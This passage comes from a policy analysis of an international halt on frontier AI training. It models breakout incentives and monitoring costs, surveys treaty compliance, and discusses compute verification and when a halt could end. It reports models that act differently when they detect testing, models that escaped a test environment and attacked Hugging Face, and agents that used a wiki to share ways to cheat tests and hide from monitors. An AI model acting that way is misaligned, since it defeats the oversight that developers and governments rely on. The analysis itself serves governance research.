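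If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. The leader's ideas provide 81% of its progress at first but contribute less as the gap closes. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, even though it was only six months behind. The leader has those 12 months to discover the breakout and restart.

The time the follower would need to catch up in a breakout shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because it has more chips each month while the capability it has to reach stays the same. After a year of honest compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.

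Gan's payoffs follow the same order as those in the second table. They are built from a value for surviving, a larger value for controlling AI, development costs and an assumed chance of catastrophe, which is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. For each country this gives:

- 3.2 for a breakout that the rival doesn't answer
- 2.5 for pausing together
- 1.0 for racing
- 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances

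With these payoffs, a breakout stops being worth the risk once the chance of discovering it in time reaches 32%. Better monitoring raises that chance, but each country will pay at most 1.5 points for it, which is what the country gains by pausing instead of racing. At the assumed price, that much monitoring takes 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of discovery. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

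The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
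| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

The last row is a poor sign for an agreement between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. A follower with equal compute that is still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for the monitoring the parties are willing to buy. If monitoring cost half as much, such an agreement could start.

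The 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm or exposes secrets, and it treats each review of the agreement as a separate decision. Most importantly, it counts being overtaken as losing. In the example, a follower that broke out on the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting on schedule at month 36. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can exploit its temporary lead, such as in a war.

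The result that the window shrinks is more robust than the date, but it depends on compute growing during the pause. The draft treaty allows a cap on chip production, which could slow or stop that growth. Gan's model therefore gives a good reason to limit chips as well as training, although limiting chips would make the agreement more expensive for chip makers and buyers.

In Gan's game, when monitoring is good enough, each country prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, but racing remains stable if each expects the other to race. Good monitoring therefore changes the problem from restraint to coordination, but it does not guarantee a pause because the countries still have to agree to start one.

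### When fear changes the payoffs

A party that believes AI could kill everyone, itself included, has less to gain from breaking out of a halt. Suppose a breakout is worth 10 if it goes safely and −100 if it ends in catastrophe, while mutual restraint is worth 3. If p is the believed chance of catastrophe, the breakout is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p on average, or 10 − 110p. This is less than 3, the value of restraint, when p is above 7/110, or about 6.4%.

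Above that level, a party no longer wants to break out against a rival that has stopped, but it may still want to race against one that hasn't. Suppose each party believes the chance is 10%, and a second racer would win half the prize without adding to the danger. If the rival is already racing, joining is worth −5.5 and waiting is worth −10. If the rival has stopped, stopping is worth 3 and breaking out is worth −1. Each party therefore wants to do what it expects the other to do, as in the first table, and will stop if it sees at least a 53% chance that the other will.

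Shared alarm could thus partly replace enforcement. But the 6.4% threshold depends entirely on the chosen numbers. It rises to 31% if the prize is 50 instead of 10, and falls to 0.7% if the loss is 1,000 instead of 100. The researchers' median estimates in the 2023 survey, 5% and 10%, fall on either side of 6.4%, though they concern AI in general and not a single breakout.

A halt also requires every party to share the alarm, because a single party that doesn't can end it. A party that puts the danger at 1% values a breakout at 8.9, almost three times the value of restraint. Its alarmed rival may not respond, because if a second racer raised the danger from 10% to 15%, the rival would do better to keep waiting. Gan finds the same effect in a more dangerous scenario, where an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart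 isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

A company's losses also differ from the world's. Its owners can lose their investment and their lives, but they may give little weight to everyone else's losses. If they count a catastrophe as −20 when the world's loss is far greater, they will be tempted to break out unless they put the chance of catastrophe above 23%. A law that made them pay for smaller accidents would narrow that gap, but no court could collect damages after an extinction.

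Even parties that agree on the danger may not know where it begins. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Scott Barrett (2013) uses an experiment by other researchers to show why this matters. Each group had six players with €40 each. If the group put at least €120 into a fund over ten rounds, the players kept the rest of their money; otherwise, each faced a 90% chance of losing it. Only half of the ten groups succeeded, but the players couldn't talk to each other.

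Barrett argues that a treaty would have solved the players' problem. Each player would pay €20 and keep €20. If one player dropped out, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them, leaving the sixth to pay the last €36. That player could pay it and keep €4, or refuse and keep €4 on average. Either choice would cost the player €16 compared with staying in the treaty, so the others wouldn't need to punish anyone for dropping out.

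This works because everyone knows the target. When the threshold is uncertain, each contribution only makes disaster slightly less likely, and the restraint problem returns. Suppose two AI developers can each take ten small steps. Each step earns its developer 1.5 and adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100. A step adds only 1 to the developer's own expected losses, so it looks worthwhile. But if both take all ten, each earns 15 and expects to lose 20. In Barrett's model, uncertainty about where the catastrophe starts weakens cooperation much more than uncertainty about how bad it would be. For AI, finding a recognisable line that nobody should cross may therefore matter more than agreeing that the worst case is terrible.

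### Treaties that ask little

Countries keep most of their international promises, even though few treaties have strong penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that this record shows much less than it seems to, because governments choose which treaties to sign. They compare it to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy music. If they are right, the record gives less reason to expect compliance with a halt that would depend on restraint.

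"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" judges a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done anyway. In its model of two countries with 100% tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation can enforce a 5% cut. Deeper cuts increase the gain from cheating faster than the gain from cooperating, so they need longer punishments. At a discount factor of 0.95, even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

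Considerable historical evidence supports this argument. Oil tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit until 1978, when new rules required ships to carry separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded much more than most arms agreements, and its members broke it repeatedly. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced.

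The failed 1979 pledge to cut oil demand also fits this pattern, since it required a bigger change in states' behavior than a promise to release stocks. The Early Notification Convention requires so little in a normal year that its wide membership is almost no evidence of whether the same states would accept a halt to AI training.

The argument is weaker on the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War. One cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by 40% with no provision for penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have differed much from what would have happened anyway. That may be right, but a critic could object that almost any deep treaty that countries obey can be explained away like this. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union ended.

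The view they were attacking puts less weight on punishment. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments usually follow their treaties because treaties reflect their interests and because reconsidering every promise takes time and staff. When governments fall short, the cause is often vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the slowness of large changes. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the data, so threatening them would have achieved little.

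Chayes and Chayes also respond to the charge of shallowness by arguing that a treaty can start small and grow. The ozone agreement of 1985 required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them entirely by the same date. Downs and colleagues doubt that even this example was deep, and cite studies that found polluters were willing to make the first cuts voluntarily.

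If the United States or China broke an AI halt, a lack of capacity would explain little, since both could order their companies to stop. Vague wording is a more serious risk. In the 1980s the Reagan administration tested parts of a missile defence system under a treaty that prohibited testing "components". A special legal unit checked each test against detailed rules and found that the tests complied, but the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. An AI company could likewise act in good faith and still interpret a limit on "general-purpose" training in a way its rivals would reject.

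Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, finds that helping states comply and enforcing the rules against them work best together. Some European Union governments break its rules because they don't want to comply, and others because they can't. The EU gives members money, guidance and extra time, then takes them to court if they still don't comply, with financial penalties as a last resort. It has an independent commission and court to do this, whereas under the draft AI treaty the United States and China could each veto the body responsible for judging their compliance.

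Barrett (1998) argues that the main difficulty comes earlier, in deterring countries from staying outside an agreement while benefiting from what its members do. France did this during the nuclear test moratorium, and the draft AI treaty would deny chips to outsiders to prevent them from doing the same. Downs and colleagues suggest that demanding agreements may work better with fewer members, chosen because they can keep their promises. A halt that begins with the United States and China fits this approach, but it can stay small only while nobody outside it can train a dangerous model.

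## What can be seen: the trigger, the cheating and the end

Restraint is worthwhile only if rivals can discover a breakout in time to respond, so a halt depends heavily on what outsiders can see. They would need to know when to stop, whether everyone had stopped, and when it was safe to start again.

### Signs that it is time to stop

Emergency regimes mostly respond to facts that several parties can check. Traders and governments both track oil tankers, a second laboratory can retest a blood sample, and Swedish instruments picked up Chernobyl's fallout before Moscow admitted anything. Early evidence can still be poor. Ebola probably spread for three months before the alarm was raised in 2026, and the first 20 samples tested negative. The outbreak rules allow for this by having officials answer four questions about risk instead of waiting for proof.

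For an AI halt, the trigger could be the amount of training compute, a test result, an incident or a political decision.

Training compute has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before a run begins. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators already presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The developer and the owner of the chips hold the records. But it is unclear where the limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed agreements and finds strict limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

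A developer could also build a more capable system without exceeding the limit, by using better algorithms or by giving the finished model more computing time for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold imposes any duty on inference, the running of a finished model.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure something closer to the actual danger, but only once the model exists. The developer usually runs them, and outside evaluators need its permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Finding no dangerous capability is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe to continue, though finding one is a good reason to stop.

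Models also sometimes notice that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in which the model remarked that it was being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts. It also describes training that reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they knew they were being observed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

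Even a reliable test needs a rule for what happens next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's promise to "pause development when necessary" because it doesn't specify a trigger. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which countries would pause when AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. That would take the decision away from the companies, but the institutes would have to rely on the same imperfect tests.

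An incident can give outsiders their own evidence. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 attack on its systems and disclosed it without identifying the source. OpenAI confirmed the following week that its models were responsible, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports.

A quieter incident took much longer to become public. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki to share tips on cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Independent researchers documented the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

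The EU requires such reports within two days for the most severe incidents and within 15 days for other serious ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that a code of practice signed by OpenAI allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach after the company becomes aware of it. The wiki incident does not fit these categories well, because anyone may edit the site and nobody obviously suffered serious harm. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

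Gomez and colleagues would probably have escalated both cases, because they list loss of developer control as a trigger that needs no confirmed harm. For other incidents, they ask further questions about severity, spread across borders, irreversibility and near misses. Of the ten incidents they tested, five led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action.

Existing laws mostly apply only after harm occurs. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a developer may see the theft but never learn what the thieves did with the model. Developers hold most of the early evidence but have the least incentive to report it.

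Gomez and colleagues use "escalation" to mean that governments coordinate a response, which need not include a halt. A false alarm would do far more damage if it stopped training, so governments would probably demand stronger evidence before a halt and would be more likely to act too late.

Governments could also decide to stop without waiting for a test or an incident. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and Anthropic noted that the vulnerability behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems.

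A government can make a political decision before a dangerous model exists, and everyone can see that it has done so. But other countries can't easily tell whether its reasons are good. Its leaders might delay for fear of losing an election, or act to hurt a company they dislike. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on such a decision, since its limits would apply once the treaty took effect, without any further trigger.

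### Checking that nothing is happening

Anyone can use public records of a country's oil stocks to check how much it has released, but a country that halts AI training has to show that no forbidden run is taking place anywhere on its territory. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring the chips that inspectors know about, and finding hidden ones.

New chips are relatively easy to track because making them depends on TSMC and a few other companies. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to an approved data centre, then use cameras and regular counts to check that it stayed there.

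Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Later, servers around the world might roughly locate a chip by timing its replies to their signals. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its replies.

The main idea for data centres that inspectors know about is to account for all the computing time. The operator logs every job, and inspectors re-run a sample on computers that both sides trust. The operator must then show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run.

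The draft treaty's low limit makes cheating hard to detect. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in about three hours, which is about 0.4% of a month. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for about 99.6% of its chip time. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a forbidden run would occupy the whole cluster for nearly four months, which would be much harder to hide. A low limit prevents more of the dangerous models, but it leaves inspectors far less room for error.

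*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of evidence that could back each other up: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. The methods based on chips and sensors can probably be evaded until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of development, though they think physical access for inspectors could often substitute for better technology.

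Hidden chips are the weakest point. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on visibility with the draft treaty's estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

| Size of site | How visible it is | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Difficult to conceal | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 H100s | Has large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot | 28 hours |
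| 1,000 H100s | Has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |

Satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. That threshold comes from a single study, in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. As algorithms improved and the limit on training fell, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

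Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of the others, but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines another hiding place, the seabed. Nobody had previously made a serious study of how to detect a data centre there.

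A large data centre is still far easier to find than a new virus, because it stays in one place and needs a large power supply. In 2026, the Ebola virus had reached Uganda before any laboratory identified it.

A cheater could also spread a training run across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates this with sites too small for the draft treaty to monitor. In the simulation, 101 sites matched the training compute of GPT-4, and 625 matched that of Llama 3.1-405B, a Meta model that used 38 times the treaty's limit. At $500,000 a site, the price of 16 H100s, the chips for 625 sites would cost about $300 million, which many governments could afford. Distributed training is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding secret data centres.

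### Research that needs few chips

Checking a ban on research is even harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would let someone keep 16 of these chips without declaring them.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a secret team would eventually want a large cluster to test its ideas and train a model. If that cluster were monitored, inspectors could catch the team by reviewing its code for unfamiliar methods. They could do nothing about a team that had its own large, hidden cluster.

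Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban and considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising for finding secret projects. Governments could offer asylum to informants and their families, or pay rewards as the US financial regulator does. Its programme has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also station inspectors inside AI companies, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978.

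Mandatory international inspections are another option, but their record is discouraging. Although the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, no member has ever demanded one.

Many of these methods work because secret research needs skilled people, who might talk. If AI systems could do the research, a secret project would need only chips and a capable model. This is partly why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. The leading companies are already automating much of their research.

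### Deciding that it is over

An oil crisis ends when supplies recover, which everyone can see in the export figures. Health officials can declare an Ebola outbreak over after a 42-day countdown. A halt gives researchers time to make AI training safer but doesn't itself make training safer, so the halt can end only when someone judges that the researchers have succeeded.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties and finds no treaty that specifies when its purpose has been achieved. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke therefore compares seven possible conditions for raising a limit on training compute, which would probably be raised in several steps. The ratings in the table are Finke's.

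| Condition for relaxing the halt | Accuracy about the risk | Ease of verification | Freedom left to states | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | Medium | High | Low | The halt may outlast the danger |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | Developers can prepare to race when it expires |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Members may dispute the reason |
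| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Someone could cause incidents to prolong the halt |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | States may never agree to create it |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Experts disagree about how to measure it |
| Conditions set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Members join without knowing the terms |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, which favours making the end of the halt depend on progress in safety and preparedness. One way to judge progress is to ask a council of experts how likely a catastrophe would be over the next 25 years with and without the halt. But governments might weigh the risks differently, and might not want to join an agreement that let the council decide for them.

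A narrower technical test would be easier to apply but could give the wrong result. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Limits based on the earlier result would have been relaxed too soon under a treaty.

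A halt that could be lifted only when AI incidents stopped might never end, since one database recorded 370 of them in 2025. Even a long period without incidents would be weak evidence that more capable models were safe, because the halt would have prevented anyone from building them.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement and a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. The notice period is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one.

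The five-year period would give researchers time to work out better conditions, but it creates a deadline. An extension seems to need the members' agreement, so a country wanting to resume training could wait five years and refuse. Its rivals would expect this and start preparing, and the threat to end cooperation would deter less cheating as the deadline approached. A halt that lasted until everyone agreed to lift it would avoid this problem, but a country that was ahead when training stopped would have a reason to keep saying that the evidence of safety was inadequate.

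## Which lessons carry over to an AI halt

People preparing for an AI halt could borrow at least eight lessons from the earlier cases. Lessons that save time or improve information can help even when people don't want to stop. But some companies and governments would lose heavily in a halt, so lessons that worked only because everyone wanted to act will probably fail.

### Prepare before the crisis

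IEA members could agree on the oil release of March 2026 a day after meeting because they had built up the stocks and set rules for dividing the effort years earlier. A halt requires even more slow preparation, such as counting chips, training inspectors and building computers that both sides trust. Governments can also prepare by holding drills, keeping lists of experts and contact points, and passing the laws they would need to stop a training run.

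*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, recommends drafting treaties before governments are willing to sign them. Its example is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used mainly in cooling. A full draft existed years before governments were ready, which sped up the final agreement. A draft AI treaty would settle the scope and main duties early, and negotiators could add or drop other parts to suit the crisis.

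A draft treaty on AI goes out of date much faster than one on refrigerants. The draft by Scher and colleagues set its training limit in 2025, and better algorithms had probably used up the safety margin by the end of 2026. Monitoring also needs upkeep, and Mengesha warns that without steady funding it decays into periodic check-ins that provide neither early warning nor useful intelligence.

With that upkeep, the lesson holds. Preparation saves time whatever the participants' motives, but it can't make an unwilling government stop.

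### Inform first, decide separately

Under the outbreak rules, governments report and WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, so a warning can go out before the facts are certain. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), workshop slides from the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction for AI.

Keeping the duty to report separate from the duty to stop also makes sense for an AI halt. A company that had to stop training every time it reported something odd would report less. But a halt needs both duties, and the nuclear notification treaty contains only the duty to report.

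The United States and China are now building something similar for AI. On 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they announced a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold talks in November on AI's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the talks to cover testing methods and direct alerts about serious incidents.

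The most detailed design predates the agreement. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a voluntary channel between civilian agencies that would carry only technical information. It would cover dangers both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, and criminals stealing a model. Officials would deal with hostile acts by either government through other channels.

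Elmgren and Koh want American and Chinese officials to use the AI channel regularly between emergencies, because of problems with older hotlines. China did not answer American calls after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military plane collided near Hainan in 2001. Another telephone link, between the two defence ministries, requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Godek and Elmgren add in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that talks between the two countries have lasted when meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides found them useful.

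A near miss that CNN reported in September shows where a direct line might help. In the spring, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report that wrongly said a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the error. Neither government has linked this incident to the new channel, but both would want to clear up such a mistake quickly.

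Much about the channel was still undecided in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, the leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process".

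The channel also does not call for either country to slow down. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. He also said American AI companies needed to keep their lead, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

AI warnings can also help the reporter's rivals, a risk that disease warnings mostly don't carry. When a developer reports that a new training method produced a model with dangerous hacking skills, its rivals learn that the method works, whereas an Ebola report from Congo gives other governments nothing they could use to overtake it. Alerts would have to describe the danger and the defences without explaining how to reproduce the result.

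### Evidence from outside

Because WHO can publish without a government's consent, a government that expects the news to come out anyway gains less by staying silent. News of AI incidents that affect outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face, can come out in the same way, but a dangerous result from a test inside a company may not.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest monitoring AI systems through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch markets before inspecting a firm. They admit this isn't enough, and it would miss an unreleased model.

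The lesson therefore holds only if governments create the outside evidence. They could place evaluators inside companies, protect employees who speak up, and give inspectors the right to see test records. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when the evaluators find something inconvenient.

Outside evidence should lead to an inspection before a halt. Otherwise a company could stop a rival's training with a false tip.

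### Pay or protect whoever goes first

More African countries reported meningitis once reporting it got them vaccines, and Ukraine agreed to close Chernobyl in return for money. Compensation can persuade countries to take unwelcome actions, but an AI developer would lose more from a halt than those countries did, including its position relative to rivals.

Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping alone for three months would cost a developer $900 million. If the developer hides a dangerous result, it estimates a 30% chance that someone will reveal the result. It would then have to pay a fine and stop anyway. Hiding the result has a lower expected cost than stopping if the fine is less than $2.1 billion.

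| Situation | Cost of stopping | Chance of exposure | Fine needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stops alone | $900 million | 30% | $2.1 billion |
| Exposure is more likely | $900 million | 60% | $600 million |
| Rivals stop too | $300 million | 30% | $700 million |

Making rivals stop as well, or doubling the chance of exposure, has as much effect here as adding well over a billion dollars to the fine. A government could also pay part of the cost. Paying for each dangerous capability reported would reward companies for building dangerous models, so it would be safer to pay for verified idle chips, as long as the payment stayed below what the chips could earn.

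Ukraine closed Chernobyl before most of the promised loans arrived, so a company or country asked to stop training should also want the money in a third party's account first. With these changes, the lesson holds for companies, but it applies much less to the United States and China, because neither could easily pay the other enough to give up a military lead.

### Triggers that act by themselves

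Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when instruments show a fault. Both happen automatically, so nobody has to be persuaded first. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends similar circuit breakers for accidents such as AI agents interacting too quickly for people to supervise. Disconnecting the agents from each other ends that kind of problem.

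A pause in training would not remove a dangerous ability that a model already had. If an AI were deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher would have officials authorise each of a series of increasingly severe steps, rather than rely on automatic switches.

Companies also have reason to resist fixed triggers because, as Mengesha points out, vague commitments preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Badly chosen triggers can discredit the system, because repeated false alarms create pressure to relax it.

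Those objections are weaker when the pause is short. By the earlier estimate, leaving 100,000 H100 chips idle costs about $65 million a month, or $15 million a week. Ten week-long false alarms would cost $150 million in hardware, compared with $780 million for one mistaken year-long halt. The real losses would be higher in both cases, but a week's delay rarely decides a race in which the leaders are months apart.

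The lesson holds if the automatic trigger starts only a short pause. A longer halt would need a separate decision, based on what people learned during the pause.

### A club of friends

The IEA began as a group of oil importers with similar interests. Countries outside it benefited from the 2026 release of oil stocks without contributing, but they didn't undo its effect. An outsider that kept training frontier models, however, could undo an AI halt.

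The countries most willing to halt together are the wrong ones to start with. If the American lead is six to twelve months, a halt by the United States and its allies could last about that long before Chinese developers caught up. The members would then have to resume training or fall behind. This short pause could still be useful, but its length would depend on how fast Chinese developers progressed.

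This lesson does not work as a way to begin a lasting halt. The nuclear test moratorium started with the three countries that had tested weapons, two of them allies and the third their main enemy. An AI halt could also start small, but its members would have to be the countries able to train frontier models, whether or not they were allies.

Allied countries can still do much of the preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues want their AI safety institutes to form teams of experts who could respond quickly to an incident, building on groups such as the G7 that already share intelligence. The allies could also develop inspection methods and test them on their own data centres before asking China to accept them.

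### Freedom without penalties

IEA members delivered most of their oil in 2026 without any threat of penalties, but voluntary compliance failed for the demand cuts of 1979 and for WHO's advice against travel bans.

Leaving implementation to each member works when members want the result anyway, but this lesson does not carry over to a halt. A government that allowed its companies a little more training than other governments did would gain an advantage, and without inspections it could claim that it was only interpreting the rules differently.

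Members could still choose their own methods. China might order its companies to stop while the United States passed a law or bought the chips, provided inspectors could confirm the same result in both countries. The penalty for breaking the rules also needn't be dramatic. Ports could detain an oil tanker that lacked the right certificate, and under a halt, a member that refused an inspection could similarly lose access to new chips.

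### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid progress on international AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. In their view, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies, and China can't accept inspections that would reveal its models to outsiders. A serious AI disaster could make inaction worse than cooperation. It would also weaken the groups that normally block agreements and give leaders less time to delay.

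In the financial crash of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and central banks already had the powers and expertise to respond. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks.

The second crisis was WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Britain reorganised its defences after the attack cost its health service £92 million. Little changed internationally, because no institution had authority over the problem.

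Covid-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count but produced little lasting cooperation. Governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines, and WHO could not enforce its advice.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that agreement is most likely when the cause of a crisis is clear, the major powers suffer equally, the public trusts the experts, and a suitable institution already exists. They don't want a crisis, and they call their approach "second-best".

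People in AI policy often use "warning shot" to mean a smaller disaster that reveals a larger danger. Responses to such disasters in nuclear power have varied widely. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania released little radiation and led to no treaty, though American plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe and led to two treaties within five months, one on warnings and one on assistance. It also led operators elsewhere to copy the American institute. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only on a non-binding plan.

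The ozone layer is the most encouraging case. Scientists proposed in 1974 that common industrial chemicals were destroying it, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 other scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By that time a UN agency had prepared a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had alternatives to sell.

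In the successful cases, the harm crossed borders and had a clear cause, a trusted body could organise the talks, the important countries had compatible interests, and someone had a workable solution ready. These conditions are a rough guide, because they overlap and come from a few famous cases whose outcomes we already know.

The content of the agreements matters as much as how quickly they came. The Chernobyl treaties did not close any reactors. The Montreal Protocol did require restraint, but manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model. After the financial crash, each government imposed the new rules on banks it already regulated. None of these crises made rival powers give up a technology that both expected to be decisive.

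An AI disaster might also divide the United States and China. If an American model caused it, China could demand that American companies stop while its own continued. If the cause was unclear, each government could blame the other, as happened with Covid-19.

The Hugging Face breach was a small warning shot. A voluntary accord, the incident channel and calls for slower progress followed, but by early December neither country had limited frontier training by law. A larger disaster might prompt stronger action, but it might also be the catastrophe that a halt was meant to prevent. Relying on a crisis is therefore a bad plan, though governments should still have a treaty ready in case a crisis comes.

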